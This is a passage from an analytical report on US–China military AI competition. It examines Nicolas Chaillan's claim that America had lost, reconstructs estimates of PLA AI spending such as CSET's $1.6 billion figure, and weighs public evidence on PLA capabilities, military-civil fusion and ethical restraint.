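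Iyer had a department to defend and offered little evidence, but the Pentagon's AI chief had reached a similar view before the row began. In Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI* (2020), Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Joint AI Center, judged America ahead in the sophistication and breadth of the AI that mattered most for warfare. He said the open question was how quickly the Pentagon could adopt it. Chaillan's best argument was also about adoption, which Iyer's point about who had the best technology did not address. According to the podcast summary of another version of his interview with American Thought Leaders, Chaillan accepted that American companies still led but said they would not share their technology with the military.

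Outside experts mostly argued about civilian industry, which does not show what the PLA had in service. Michael Orme, a China specialist at the research firm GlobalData, told Verdict that Chaillan was right, citing China's data, its surveillance state and a large new AI model from Beijing. The Next Web called Chaillan's claim propaganda and pointed out that Google was worth about 18 times as much as the Chinese search company Baidu.

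The Council on Foreign Relations blog post *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* (2021) offered a more useful rebuttal. It argued that AI techniques spread too fast for anyone to keep a lead by inventing them first, so the advantage would go to the military that integrated them best. On that view, a US defeat was far from settled, though the post also supported Chaillan's diagnosis by describing much of the Pentagon's data as unlabelled and scattered. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist whom The Washington Times presented as less pessimistic, said that "we haven't lost yet" but could without investment, which is nearly what Chaillan wrote in his correction.

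### His commercial interests

Verdict reported that when Chaillan gave the interview, his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity start-up that sold to federal agencies and companies. He therefore stood to gain from alarm about "kindergarten level" defences. In 2022 he joined the advisory board of Exovera, which makes AI software for the US government (Exovera 2022).

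His larger stake in AI came in 2023, when he founded Ask Sage, which gives government users access to many companies' AI models through one service. According to Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, the company worked under an Army contract worth up to $49 million and won another $10 million from the Pentagon's AI office. In November 2025 the contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million in cash. A month later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a rival service built on models from Google and later OpenAI. Chaillan, by then BigBear's chief technology officer, called the launch "stupid, wasteful and moronic". (Koppelman and Spendley's publisher has an affiliate that was betting against BigBear's shares.) Chaillan left that post in March 2026 and stayed on as an adviser, according to GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai's Strong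 Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report*.

Chaillan founded Ask Sage two years after he gave the warning, so his interest in the company cannot easily explain it. That interest is more relevant to what he said afterwards. In *The DeepSeek Psyop Explained* (Jekielek, 2025), he urged the Pentagon to stop building its own AI tools and buy from companies, naming his own among them, because the Pentagon was "at least five years behind China".

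### Can anyone test the forecast?

Chaillan's period of fifteen to twenty years from October 2021 ends between 2036 and 2041. He told the *Financial Times* that whether it took a war was "kind of anecdotal", so a battlefield result cannot be the only test. His explanations point to adoption. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, also calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" in an interview summarised by Rodriguez.

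A fair version of the forecast might be that by October 2036 the PLA will routinely use effective AI in more of its main tasks, including intelligence analysis, targeting, logistics and cyber defence, than American forces do, and that the gap will still be widening. People with access to both countries' classified assessments could judge this best, but outsiders could get a rough answer from published exercises, contracts and deployments. Since "no fighting chance" implies near-certainty, an American lead in 2036 would count heavily against him.

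Chaillan's correction makes his forecast harder to refute, because it adds a condition missing from his words in the *Financial Times*: the forecast applies only if America fails to "wake up". His own remedies could define waking up as compulsory training for the officials who buy software, modern development methods in all new programmes, and money for shared services. He would then be wrong if the Pentagon ignored these remedies and still kept pace, but if it adopted them and kept pace, he could say that it had listened.

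Five years on, "already over" looks wrong as a description of the technology. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, and the best open Chinese models were some months behind. The Pentagon has also shown that it can distribute commercial AI quickly. Koppelman and Spendley report that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users within two months, and that five of the six military branches had made it their standard platform. But the service was limited to unclassified work, and the number of users does not show that American forces would fight better. No comparable figure exists for the PLA, whose use of AI is much harder to observe.

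Chaillan's 2025 claim can be checked sooner. If he meant that the Pentagon was five years behind in using AI chatbots, the PLA must have had tools by early 2020 like those American personnel were using in 2025, but no Chinese company had released such a model by then. If he meant that catching up would take five years, the claim can be checked in 2030. He also told Jekielek that he had "always said" America was doing well and only the Pentagon was losing, and blamed his French accent for the confusion. The 2021 podcast summary partly supports him, but he did not make that distinction in the quoted interview or in the correction.

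### How others used the claim

Senator Mike Rounds, the first politician to take up Chaillan's resignation, stayed close to the letter. At a Senate hearing shortly before the interview appeared, he cited the departure as a sign of too little investment in joint command and control and of trouble keeping talented staff. Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021) instead presented China as the reason for the resignation, which Chaillan had mainly attributed to money and management. Within weeks, in Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*, he described a Chinese hypersonic test as further proof that time was running out in AI, though a missile test provides little evidence about AI.

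The original claim persisted despite the correction. In 2021 Chaillan told Jekielek, "I don't believe we've lost," but in 2025 Jekielek introduced the subject by recalling that Chaillan thought America had lost the AI war or was on the cusp of losing it.

Later speakers made similar claims without relying on him. The Washington Times (2024) reported that two industry figures warned at a symposium held by the Pentagon's AI office in February 2024 that China had caught up. Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who had served on the NSCAI, said that Chinese developers had outperformed the big American cloud companies in two areas of application, which he declined to name. He ranked large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only fourth among his worries and did not identify the top three. Moore was advising US Central Command and may have had good reasons for secrecy, but people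 outside government could not check his claims. He was also building a national security start-up, Lovelace AI.

Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, made a much narrower claim than Chaillan's and gave evidence that others could examine. He said that a model from a Chinese company run by Kai-Fu Lee was the best open model of its size, and that America should treat China as "very meaningfully caught up". But he also said that the best models were still American and that he did not expect China to surpass them. Wang warned that America could fall behind without the right methods for evaluating AI, and the Pentagon had just hired Scale AI to test and evaluate models.

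Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, later came closer to Chaillan's original words. According to the Brennan Center, he said that the West had "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blamed regulation and bureaucracy. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China was "going to win the AI race". Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reports that within hours he issued a statement saying China was "nanoseconds behind America".

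## How much does the PLA spend on AI, and where do the larger figures come from?

Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how much the PLA spends on AI. The best open estimates put it in the low billions of dollars a year around 2020, close to what the Pentagon was spending. American speakers have cited figures of $50 billion, $70 billion and $150 billion for China, but most of these measure something other than military spending, such as the sales of the whole Chinese AI industry.

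### Why no official figure exists

China publishes its total defence budget, which was $209 billion in 2021, but little about how the PLA divides it. The last detailed breakdown, for 2017, put equipment at about 41 per cent of the total and had no separate line for AI. According to the Pentagon, the published total also omits several major categories of military spending.

A more open budget would help only partly, because militaries rarely buy AI by itself. When an army buys a drone that can recognise vehicles, the price covers the airframe, camera, radio link and software, and an analyst has to decide how much of it counts as AI. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, point out that American budget documents rarely separate these costs either. The Pentagon has used the term AI for any machine that can do work for which people would ordinarily need their own intelligence,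 a definition broad enough to include decades-old autopilots. AI is also mostly intangible, as testimony from the think tank CNAS (2024) notes, so analysts cannot count it the way they count ships.

### How CSET reached $1.6 billion

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed open estimate. The PLA and China's state-owned arms companies publish notices of many of their purchases. CSET collected 66,207 notices published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced that a supplier had won an equipment contract, and 18,354 of those were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. The goods ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones.

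The researchers searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, including the Chinese for "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education, which matched "learning", and ordinary factory machinery, which matched "automatic". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

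To turn this share into money, they assumed that equipment still took 41 per cent of the PLA's budget, or about $86 billion. If AI's share of that money matched its share of the public contracts, the annual total would be:

343 ÷ 18,354 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending. The method counts an order for ball bearings the same as an order for drones. If the average AI contract were worth half as much as the average non-AI contract, the estimate would fall to about $0.8 billion, and if it were worth twice as much, the estimate would rise to about $3.2 billion.

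Only 205 of the 343 notices included prices, which totaled about $49 million, or roughly $240,000 per contract. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, apparently a mistake for about 350 million.) If the other contracts cost the same on average, the whole sample would amount to about $120 million a year. More than 90% of the $1.6 billion estimate is therefore inferred from the size of the equipment budget.

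Fedasiuk and colleagues also used a broad definition of AI, and a stricter one would lower the figure. They included most contracts for "intelligent" equipment, down to a $1,300 alarm system. Of the 343 contracts, 121 concerned intelligent or autonomous vehicles. They could not tell how many of those vehicles used machine learning, or even which were autonomous and which had a remote pilot.

Secrecy, on the other hand, could make the estimate too low. About one in eight equipment awards was not public, and according to the notes to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, the PLA had blanked out parts of some public ones. The researchers thought that the largest programmes were probably secret or otherwise missing, and that much of the money for a young technology would go to research, not finished products. For these reasons they called $1.6 billion a floor. It is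 a reasonable low estimate but not a strict minimum, because AI's share of the money could be smaller than its share of the contracts.

About one in 20 of the public equipment contracts awarded by the PLA's service branches (the army, navy, air force, rocket force and Strategic Support Force) related to AI. The rate was much lower among the state companies and institutes that awarded most of the contracts. Applying the service branches' rate to the whole equipment budget would give an alternative estimate of about $4.3 billion.

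### Estimates of research spending

Two years earlier, Acharya and Arnold had estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. For civilian work, they took the finance ministry's research totals and estimated AI's share from grants and calls for proposals, arriving at $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

Acharya and Arnold's military estimate needed more guesswork. The ministry reported about $45 billion of science and technology spending without assigning it to any listed purpose. Earlier scholars had presumed that some of this unassigned money was military and that about 60 per cent of it went on research and development. Acharya and Arnold therefore reasoned that defence research could have cost up to $27 billion if all the unassigned money was military, which they thought highly unlikely. They had no evidence that the PLA favoured AI more or less than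 civilian agencies did, so they assumed that AI took between 1 and 10 per cent of defence research spending. This gave a range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, which they reported with "very low certainty". They asked readers to treat their figures only as rough orders of magnitude.

Fedasiuk and colleagues treated $2.7 billion as the upper end of PLA spending on AI and $1.6 billion as the lower end. But the higher figure covers research and the lower one covers equipment, so it makes more sense to add them, which gives about $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion a year. This may count some spending twice, since PLA research institutes awarded some of the equipment contracts.

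These figures are now old, and newer records are more informative about the number of contracts than their value. A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. The PLA has probably bought more AI since 2020, but the two datasets may cover different buyers and use different definitions, so the comparison doesn't show that spending has nearly tripled. OODA Loop's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* gives a much larger figure, a projection of nearly $100 billion for 2025, but that figure combines the Chinese state and the private sector.

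### What Alexandr Wang told Congress

The best-known claim that China outspends America on AI comes from Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. He made three different comparisons in his testimony to a House subcommittee on July 18, 2023 (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024).

In his opening statement, Wang said that China was investing "the full power of its industrial base" in AI and was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". Later, answering a question about private investment, he said that China was also investing "3X more" in "military implementations". He said the PLA was spending "somewhere between 1 to 2 percent of their overall budget into artificial intelligence", while the Pentagon was spending "somewhere between .1 and .2 percent" of its budget.

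The Chinese side of the first comparison appears to rest on a figure of $14.75 billion, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). The figure came from a forecast by the market research firm IDC of China's whole AI market, including private companies' spending on software, hardware and services. Wang was therefore comparing all Chinese spending on AI with the US government's spending alone. IDC's forecasts ranked the United States first and China second, according to Gao's *China's spending on AI systems will pass $26.7 billion by 2026*, so comparing the two markets would have reversed the result.

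A strict reading of Wang's sentence allows for this, since "they" could mean the whole of China. News outlets resolved the ambiguity in different ways. Fox News reported that the Chinese government was spending three times as much as the American government, while Time reported that China was spending three times more than "the U.S.", without mentioning either government.

Wang's claim about budget shares is better supported. He gave no source for it at the hearing, but both halves are close to numbers in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*. His "1 to 2 percent" resembles the report's 1.9 per cent, although that was a share of equipment contracts, not of the PLA's whole budget. CSET's estimate of $1.6 billion is about 0.8 per cent of the whole budget. *Harnessed Lightning* also put the Pentagon's 2020 spending on AI at between $800 million and $1.3 billion, which is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its budget.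 The American figure excludes drones and other autonomous systems, on which the Pentagon spent another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, while the Chinese figure includes them.

Before Wang spoke, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, told the hearing that China was spending "almost 10 times as much" on AI as the United States, as a percentage of its military budget. If both sides' autonomous systems count, the PLA's share was about 1.1 to 2.2 times the Pentagon's.

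### From shares to dollars

A country can devote a larger share of its military budget to AI and still spend less on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the Pentagon has a budget of 100 units and spends 1 per cent of it on AI, while the PLA has 25 units and spends 3 per cent. The PLA then spends 0.75 units on AI and the Pentagon spends 1. The ratio of their AI spending is the ratio of their budgets times the ratio of their shares, here 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

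With real budgets, the first ratio is about 0.29. China's official military budget for 2021 was $209 billion. *Harnessed Lightning* says that $243 billion for equipment made up 34 per cent of the Pentagon's request, which implies a US budget of about $715 billion. The table repeats the calculation with different definitions of AI spending.

| What counts as AI spending | PLA | Pentagon | PLA ÷ Pentagon |
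|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's percentages | $2.1–4.2 billion | $0.7–1.4 billion | about 3 |
| PLA equipment with autonomy; Pentagon AI without it | $1.6 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | 1.2–2.0 |
| Autonomy on both sides; PLA research left out | $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 0.3–0.6 |
| Autonomy and research on both sides | $1.9–4.3 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 0.4–1.7 |
| The same, at Chinese prices | $3.2–7.3 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | 0.7–2.9 |

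Wang's "3X more" for military AI follows from his percentages, but he made the mistake of using a wide definition for China and a narrow one for America. The fourth row is the fairest comparison at market exchange rates, but it cannot show who spent more. CSET similarly called the PLA's investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", which the South China Morning Post reported as the PLA possibly spending "as much or even more".

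The last row adjusts for purchasing power, because engineers and many goods cost less in China than in the United States. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that the yuan had more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, but they seem to have misread their source. The OECD series they cite gives the number of yuan needed to buy what one dollar buys in the United States, which is a little over four. At an exchange rate of about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, a dollar's worth of yuan therefore buys up to 1.7 times as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States.

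Even an adjustment of 1.7 is probably too high for military AI. It suits salaries and locally made airframes, but not advanced chips, which Chinese buyers have had to get from abroad. One PLA supplier in the 2020 sample, a maker of speech recognition software, relied on processors from the American company Nvidia. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote a warning that general price comparisons do not capture the costs of many military items.

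Estimates of the Pentagon's AI spending are no more certain than those for the PLA. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government analysis that put the Pentagon's planned AI research for 2020 at $4 billion, at least three times the estimates of its AI spending that Fedasiuk and colleagues used for the same year. Contract figures vary even more. The Pentagon's commitments under AI contracts rose from $190 million to $557 million in the year to August 2023, according to a Brookings Institution study reported by Time. The potential value of all federal AI contracts, which assumes agencies use every option, reached $4.6 billion in the same period.

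Some of the variation comes from differences in what is labelled AI. Fortune's *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* (2024) found that government records did not classify Palantir's contract for Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, as AI, although it was worth up to $480 million. More recently, Brookings counted new contracts with a potential value of about $4.1 billion in the two industry categories that make up 98 per cent of federal AI spending. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* describes nearly all of that spending as defence-oriented. Whether the Pentagon's 2027 drone request belongs in the total depends on whether autonomy counts as AI.

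### The $150 billion target

In March 2018 Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, told reporters in Washington that "the Chinese are spending $150 billion [on AI] by 2030". C4ISRNET (2018) reported that he hoped the United States would spend more than the $1.2 billion it was spending then, which was less than a hundredth of the figure he gave for China.

The number comes from China's 2017 AI development plan, which called for an AI industry with annual revenue of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion. The target was for companies' revenue and did not commit the government to spend anything like that amount.

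The confusion began the day after the plan was published. *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017) described China as "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, and in the next paragraph stated that it would create "a $150 billion domestic AI industry". The second statement was correct, as $150 billion was the planned size of the industry, not the amount the government would spend on it.

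China's industry minister valued the country's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). If officials measured the industry as the plan did, China passed its target five years early. People who cited the $150 billion target as a sign of China's industrial ambition were therefore right to take it seriously, but the figure never measured military or even public spending.

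### The $70 billion and $50 billion claims

Acharya and Arnold trace another large figure to Air Force General VeraLinn Jamieson. In July 2018 she estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or say that the money was public or for research. A year later two commentators in The Hill cited the $70 billion alongside the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research, so readers could easily take it for the Chinese government's spending on AI research. If she meant the Chinese AI market, her forecast also looks far too high, since IDC forecast that this market would be about a fifth of that size in 2023, three years later.

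Senator Chuck Schumer used a similar comparison in 2024 to promote a $32 billion plan for American AI. He said that if China invested $50 billion and the United States nothing, China would "inevitably get ahead of us". The Aspen Institute (2024) replied that this overlooked private money. Between 2013 and 2022, American AI start-ups raised $213 billion in venture capital, compared with $82 billion for Chinese ones. When a congressman raised the same objection, Wang pointed out that private investment does not automatically give the Pentagon useful weapons. Still, a comparison that includes Chinese companies has to include American ones too.

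### The best case for a higher total

The strongest evidence that open records understate the PLA's AI spending is that the contracts in them are so small. The largest AI contract in CSET's 2020 sample was worth about $3 million, while Palantir's Maven contract could be worth 160 times as much. If the PLA is building anything comparable to Maven, the sample does not include it.

The budget CSET scaled up may also be too small. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending at $252 billion, about a fifth above the official figure. Using that number would raise the estimate for equipment from $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. The PLA can also benefit from civilian research that others fund, and that funding would not appear in a procurement notice.

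A former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center has argued for a much larger public total. In testimony published by the think tank CSIS, he said that the Chinese government does not disclose its AI spending, but that the total clearly runs to tens of billions of dollars. He pointed out that two regions alone had pledged 100 billion yuan each, together about $29 billion.

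Acharya and Arnold considered such pledges and still thought it highly unlikely that China was spending tens of billions a year on AI research. Much of the money in headline announcements was meant for government "guidance funds", which take stakes in companies and try to attract private investors. By late 2018 these funds had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, and most planned to spend it over up to ten years. If the two regional pledges followed that pattern, they would provide about $1 billion a year. Acharya and Arnold estimated that guidance funds of all kinds invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018, and suspected that the true figure was lower. The two sides' totals differ so much partly because one includes investment in companies and the other covers only research, and neither shows how much the PLA received.

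For Wang's three-to-one ratio to hold with autonomous systems counted on both sides, the PLA would have had to spend between $7.5 billion and $14.4 billion on AI around 2020, or 9 to 17 per cent of its estimated equipment budget. But AI made up 1.9 per cent of its public contracts. Secret programmes could explain some of the difference, because a military has good reason to hide its most advanced projects. They would have to be very large to explain all of it, though, and the Pentagon also has secret AI programmes that outside counts miss.

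A former senior Pentagon official told Defense One (2023) that "China will be able to outspend us if they choose to do so". This warning is more defensible than Wang's because it concerns what China could afford in future rather than what it was already spending.

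## How well does the evidence on the PLA support the warnings?

Americans who call for faster military AI tend to make three claims about the PLA: that it already leads, that it adopts commercial AI faster because Chinese companies must cooperate, and that it is not constrained by ethics or law. The public evidence has grown a great deal since 2021, but most of it shows what the PLA wants to buy or show off, and much less shows what its units can do.

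| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | A PLA unit wants a capability and will pay someone to attempt it | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contract award | A supplier agreed to deliver it | Whether it worked, and how many units use it |
| Air show or parade | Someone has built a model or prototype | Whether the advertised software exists, and whether production followed |
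| Exercise | Units have used the equipment under planned conditions | How it would perform against an enemy who jams and deceives |
| Combat | How it performed against one enemy | How it would perform against another |

The PLA has no recent evidence of the last kind. China has not used large-scale force against an adversary since its 1979 war with Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Does the Pentagon report on China's military correctly judge the threat?*

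### Does the PLA lead now?

Congress has required the Pentagon to report annually on China's military for twenty-five years. The latest report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), covers events in 2024 and gives grounds for concern. By the end of that year China had more than 500 satellites that could gather intelligence, and the PLA was fielding technology to detect and track targets from orbit automatically. Its strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and it had the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. AI could make these forces more dangerous, but an advantage in satellites,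 missiles or quantity does not show that the PLA's AI is better.

On AI itself, the strongest evidence is how widely the PLA is shopping. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study, drew on more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. PLA units asked for software to pick out submarines in sonar data, to calculate the orbits of satellites, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Contract awards were rising too. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (They call this a 16 per cent increase, but their counts give 20.)

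Most of the requests were for small sums, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues caution that the documents do not show whether anyone produced a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. Outsiders cannot check the requests because they are no longer online and the study omits citations to them.

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese exhibitors displayed truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft modules meant to release swarms, and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that would direct uncrewed "wingmen". The Department of War judged their AI features to be either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. It also found that the uncrewed systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive inputs.

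That judgement deserves weight because the department played down China's strength even though a formidable rival helps it justify its budget. The department may also have had a diplomatic reason to sound calm, since the preface describes relations with China as the strongest in many years. But the executive summary warns that China's build-up has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable" and that China is accelerating its work on military AI. A member of Congress who read only the summary would miss the finding about Zhuhai. Brookings similarly complained that the 2022 edition criticised China's support for Russia without acknowledging that Beijing had refused to send weapons.

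American intelligence agencies do not claim that China is ahead. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and expects it to try to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. PLA writers rate their own side lower still. According to the Department of War, the PLA sees itself as militarily weaker than the United States, and CSET found in 2021 that the PLA regarded the United States as both a role model for AI development and a "strong enemy". Since about 2015, PLA newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make operational decisions. Officers use such complaints to press for reform, so they may exaggerate, but given these complaints it seems unlikely that the PLA believes it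 has already won.

American units have used AI in a war and can learn from its mistakes, while the PLA has only exercises and simulations. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that American planners used the Maven system and Anthropic's Claude model to help select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. American forces then struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. These numbers measure speed and do not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

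### People, records and chips

A military also needs competent people and honest records to get much out of AI. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with military personnel from the United States and five Asian and Pacific partners who had dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. Speeding up that work is one of the main purposes of military AI, so a Chinese lead should be visible there.

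Jones and colleagues also describe a command system in which each commander shares authority with a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. Purges have removed many operational commanders and reached the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. Corruption has produced defective equipment, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. Bad records are a particular problem for AI, because software that predicts engine failures or recommends which unit to send will give poor advice if it learned from falsified data.

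The study deliberately focuses on weaknesses to balance a literature that, in its view, focuses "overwhelmingly" on the PLA's strengths. It acknowledges that China has improved in almost every area. Its list of weaknesses is therefore only a partial assessment of the PLA, as a list of new Chinese missiles would be.

A shortage of advanced chips also limits the PLA. The Department of War found that poor access to high-performance chips still constrained China's AI sector in 2024. Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, buying them through shell companies and getting more out of weaker hardware. Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to buy chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. The shortage matters most for training large models and running them for many users, and much less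 for a drone that only has to recognise a tank, because a small model on a cheap chip can do that.

### When analysts expected too little

American officials have also underestimated China's military progress. In July 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said China would have no fifth-generation (stealth) fighters by 2020. The J-20 made its first flight in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and entered service in 2017. In December 2024 two Chinese companies flew sixth-generation prototypes.

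The Pentagon's 2020 forecast of China's nuclear stockpile went out of date even faster. According to Brookings, two years later the Pentagon put the stockpile at about 400 warheads and projected 1,000 to 1,500 by around 2035. Forecasts have also overestimated China, at least on AI, where General Jamieson's figure of $70 billion for Chinese spending seems to have been several times too high.

China's state industry can build aircraft and warheads in quantity once its leaders decide to pay for them. The same may be true of drones. Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones, so the PLA could probably equip its units with them in large numbers sooner than most militaries could. Manufacturing capacity alone will not get hundreds of drones to cooperate while an enemy jams their signals. But the Zhuhai exhibits date from 2024, and AI can advance a lot in two years.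 Späth reports that Ukrainian drones can already lock on to a moving target and strike it without a pilot's signal, and the PLA has studied that war closely. Some of what looked aspirational at Zhuhai may work by now.

### Do Chinese companies give the PLA faster access to AI?

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, gave the simplest version of the second claim in 2026 when it wrote that Beijing could set its technology companies to work for the PLA "tomorrow", while Washington would first need new legislation. China's policy of military-civil fusion does aim to move technology and money between civilian companies and the armed forces, and President Xi Jinping put himself in charge of it in 2017.

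Companies outside the state sector have become important suppliers to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, although some may have hidden ties. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

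State-owned enterprises still won about 63 per cent of the money in contracts with published values. They received $243 million, compared with $101 million for companies reporting no state ownership and $43 million for research institutions. Their average contract was more than four times as large as a private company's, and they remain largely protected from competition for major weapons. The Department of War says this gives them little reason to cut costs or become more efficient.

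The contracts show little sign that the PLA forces companies to work for it. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for them, and McFaul and colleagues attribute their interest to the rewards of winning: subsidies, prestige, better margins than in civilian markets and access to contracts that the PLA does not advertise. A government that could order companies to deliver would have less need to offer such rewards. Coercion may still happen, since procurement notices would not record threats. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company that turned the PLA down could suffer in its other dealings with the state.

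In many requests, the PLA required suppliers to deliver within three to six months. By the end of 2024 it was also asking them to install models from DeepSeek, a company founded the year before. DeepSeek has since become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its medical services, according to research that The Cipher Brief cites. But a short deadline for a small prototype does not mean that combat units will soon use the result. The PLA also excluded companies less than three years old from many requests, which shuts out some of the most inventive ones.

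State control can also slow adoption. In 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing steered its big technology companies away from them to help domestic chipmakers. That may make China more self-sufficient in the long run while leaving it with less computing power now than it could have had.

American companies can refuse the military's demands. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down when it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. This is the clearest example of an obstacle that the PLA probably does not face. Even so, Anthropic's model was used to help plan the strikes on Iran, and several of its competitors agreed to put their technology on classified networks. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese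 military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. They evidently wanted good commercial AI, but did not get all of it from Chinese companies.

Showing that the PLA adopts commercial AI faster than the US military would require measuring how long each takes to get a new model into routine use by its combat units. No published study does this for both countries.

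### Is the PLA free of ethical and legal restraint?

Chaillan argued in 2021 that China was investing in AI without regard to ethics. The best evidence for that is the PLA's requests for surveillance and propaganda tools. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. Others were for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, tools to recover deleted data from phones, and software to find the psychological weak points of groups the PLA might want to influence. Probasco and colleagues were surprised at how openly the PLA asked for these tools.

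People in China have few ways to stop these projects. Courts answer to the Communist Party, and journalists and campaigners who investigate the military risk prison. In the United States, a privacy group sued the NSCAI and forced it to open its meetings, which no Chinese group could expect to do with a PLA committee.

The evidence on weapons is weaker. In the 2020 contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues studied, the PLA bought command systems and automated targeting software less often than any other kind of AI, and most of these systems seemed designed to support human decisions. Fedasiuk and colleagues also warned that the PLA might turn to partly or fully autonomous systems to make up for its vulnerable communications networks. A drone that loses contact with its operator can continue its mission only if it can act alone, so any military has a practical reason to want autonomy, whatever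 its ethics.

Politics could make the PLA either more or less willing to rely on AI. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision-support software partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. That distrust might lead its leaders to rely too much on a machine's advice. But the Communist Party also values control highly, so they might hesitate to let a machine open fire without permission.

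The PLA also pays for testing. McFaul and colleagues list a university contract to analyse uncertainty in AI systems that learn by trial and error and to build an environment for verifying them. Another contract was for software that generates virtual targets to challenge a drone's AI. These tests check whether a system works, not whether its use would be lawful, but they still take time and money.

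China has also joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it carries out such reviews under its own policy. China publishes almost nothing about its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously it takes them. They also cannot verify whether China follows Xi's 2024 statement with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

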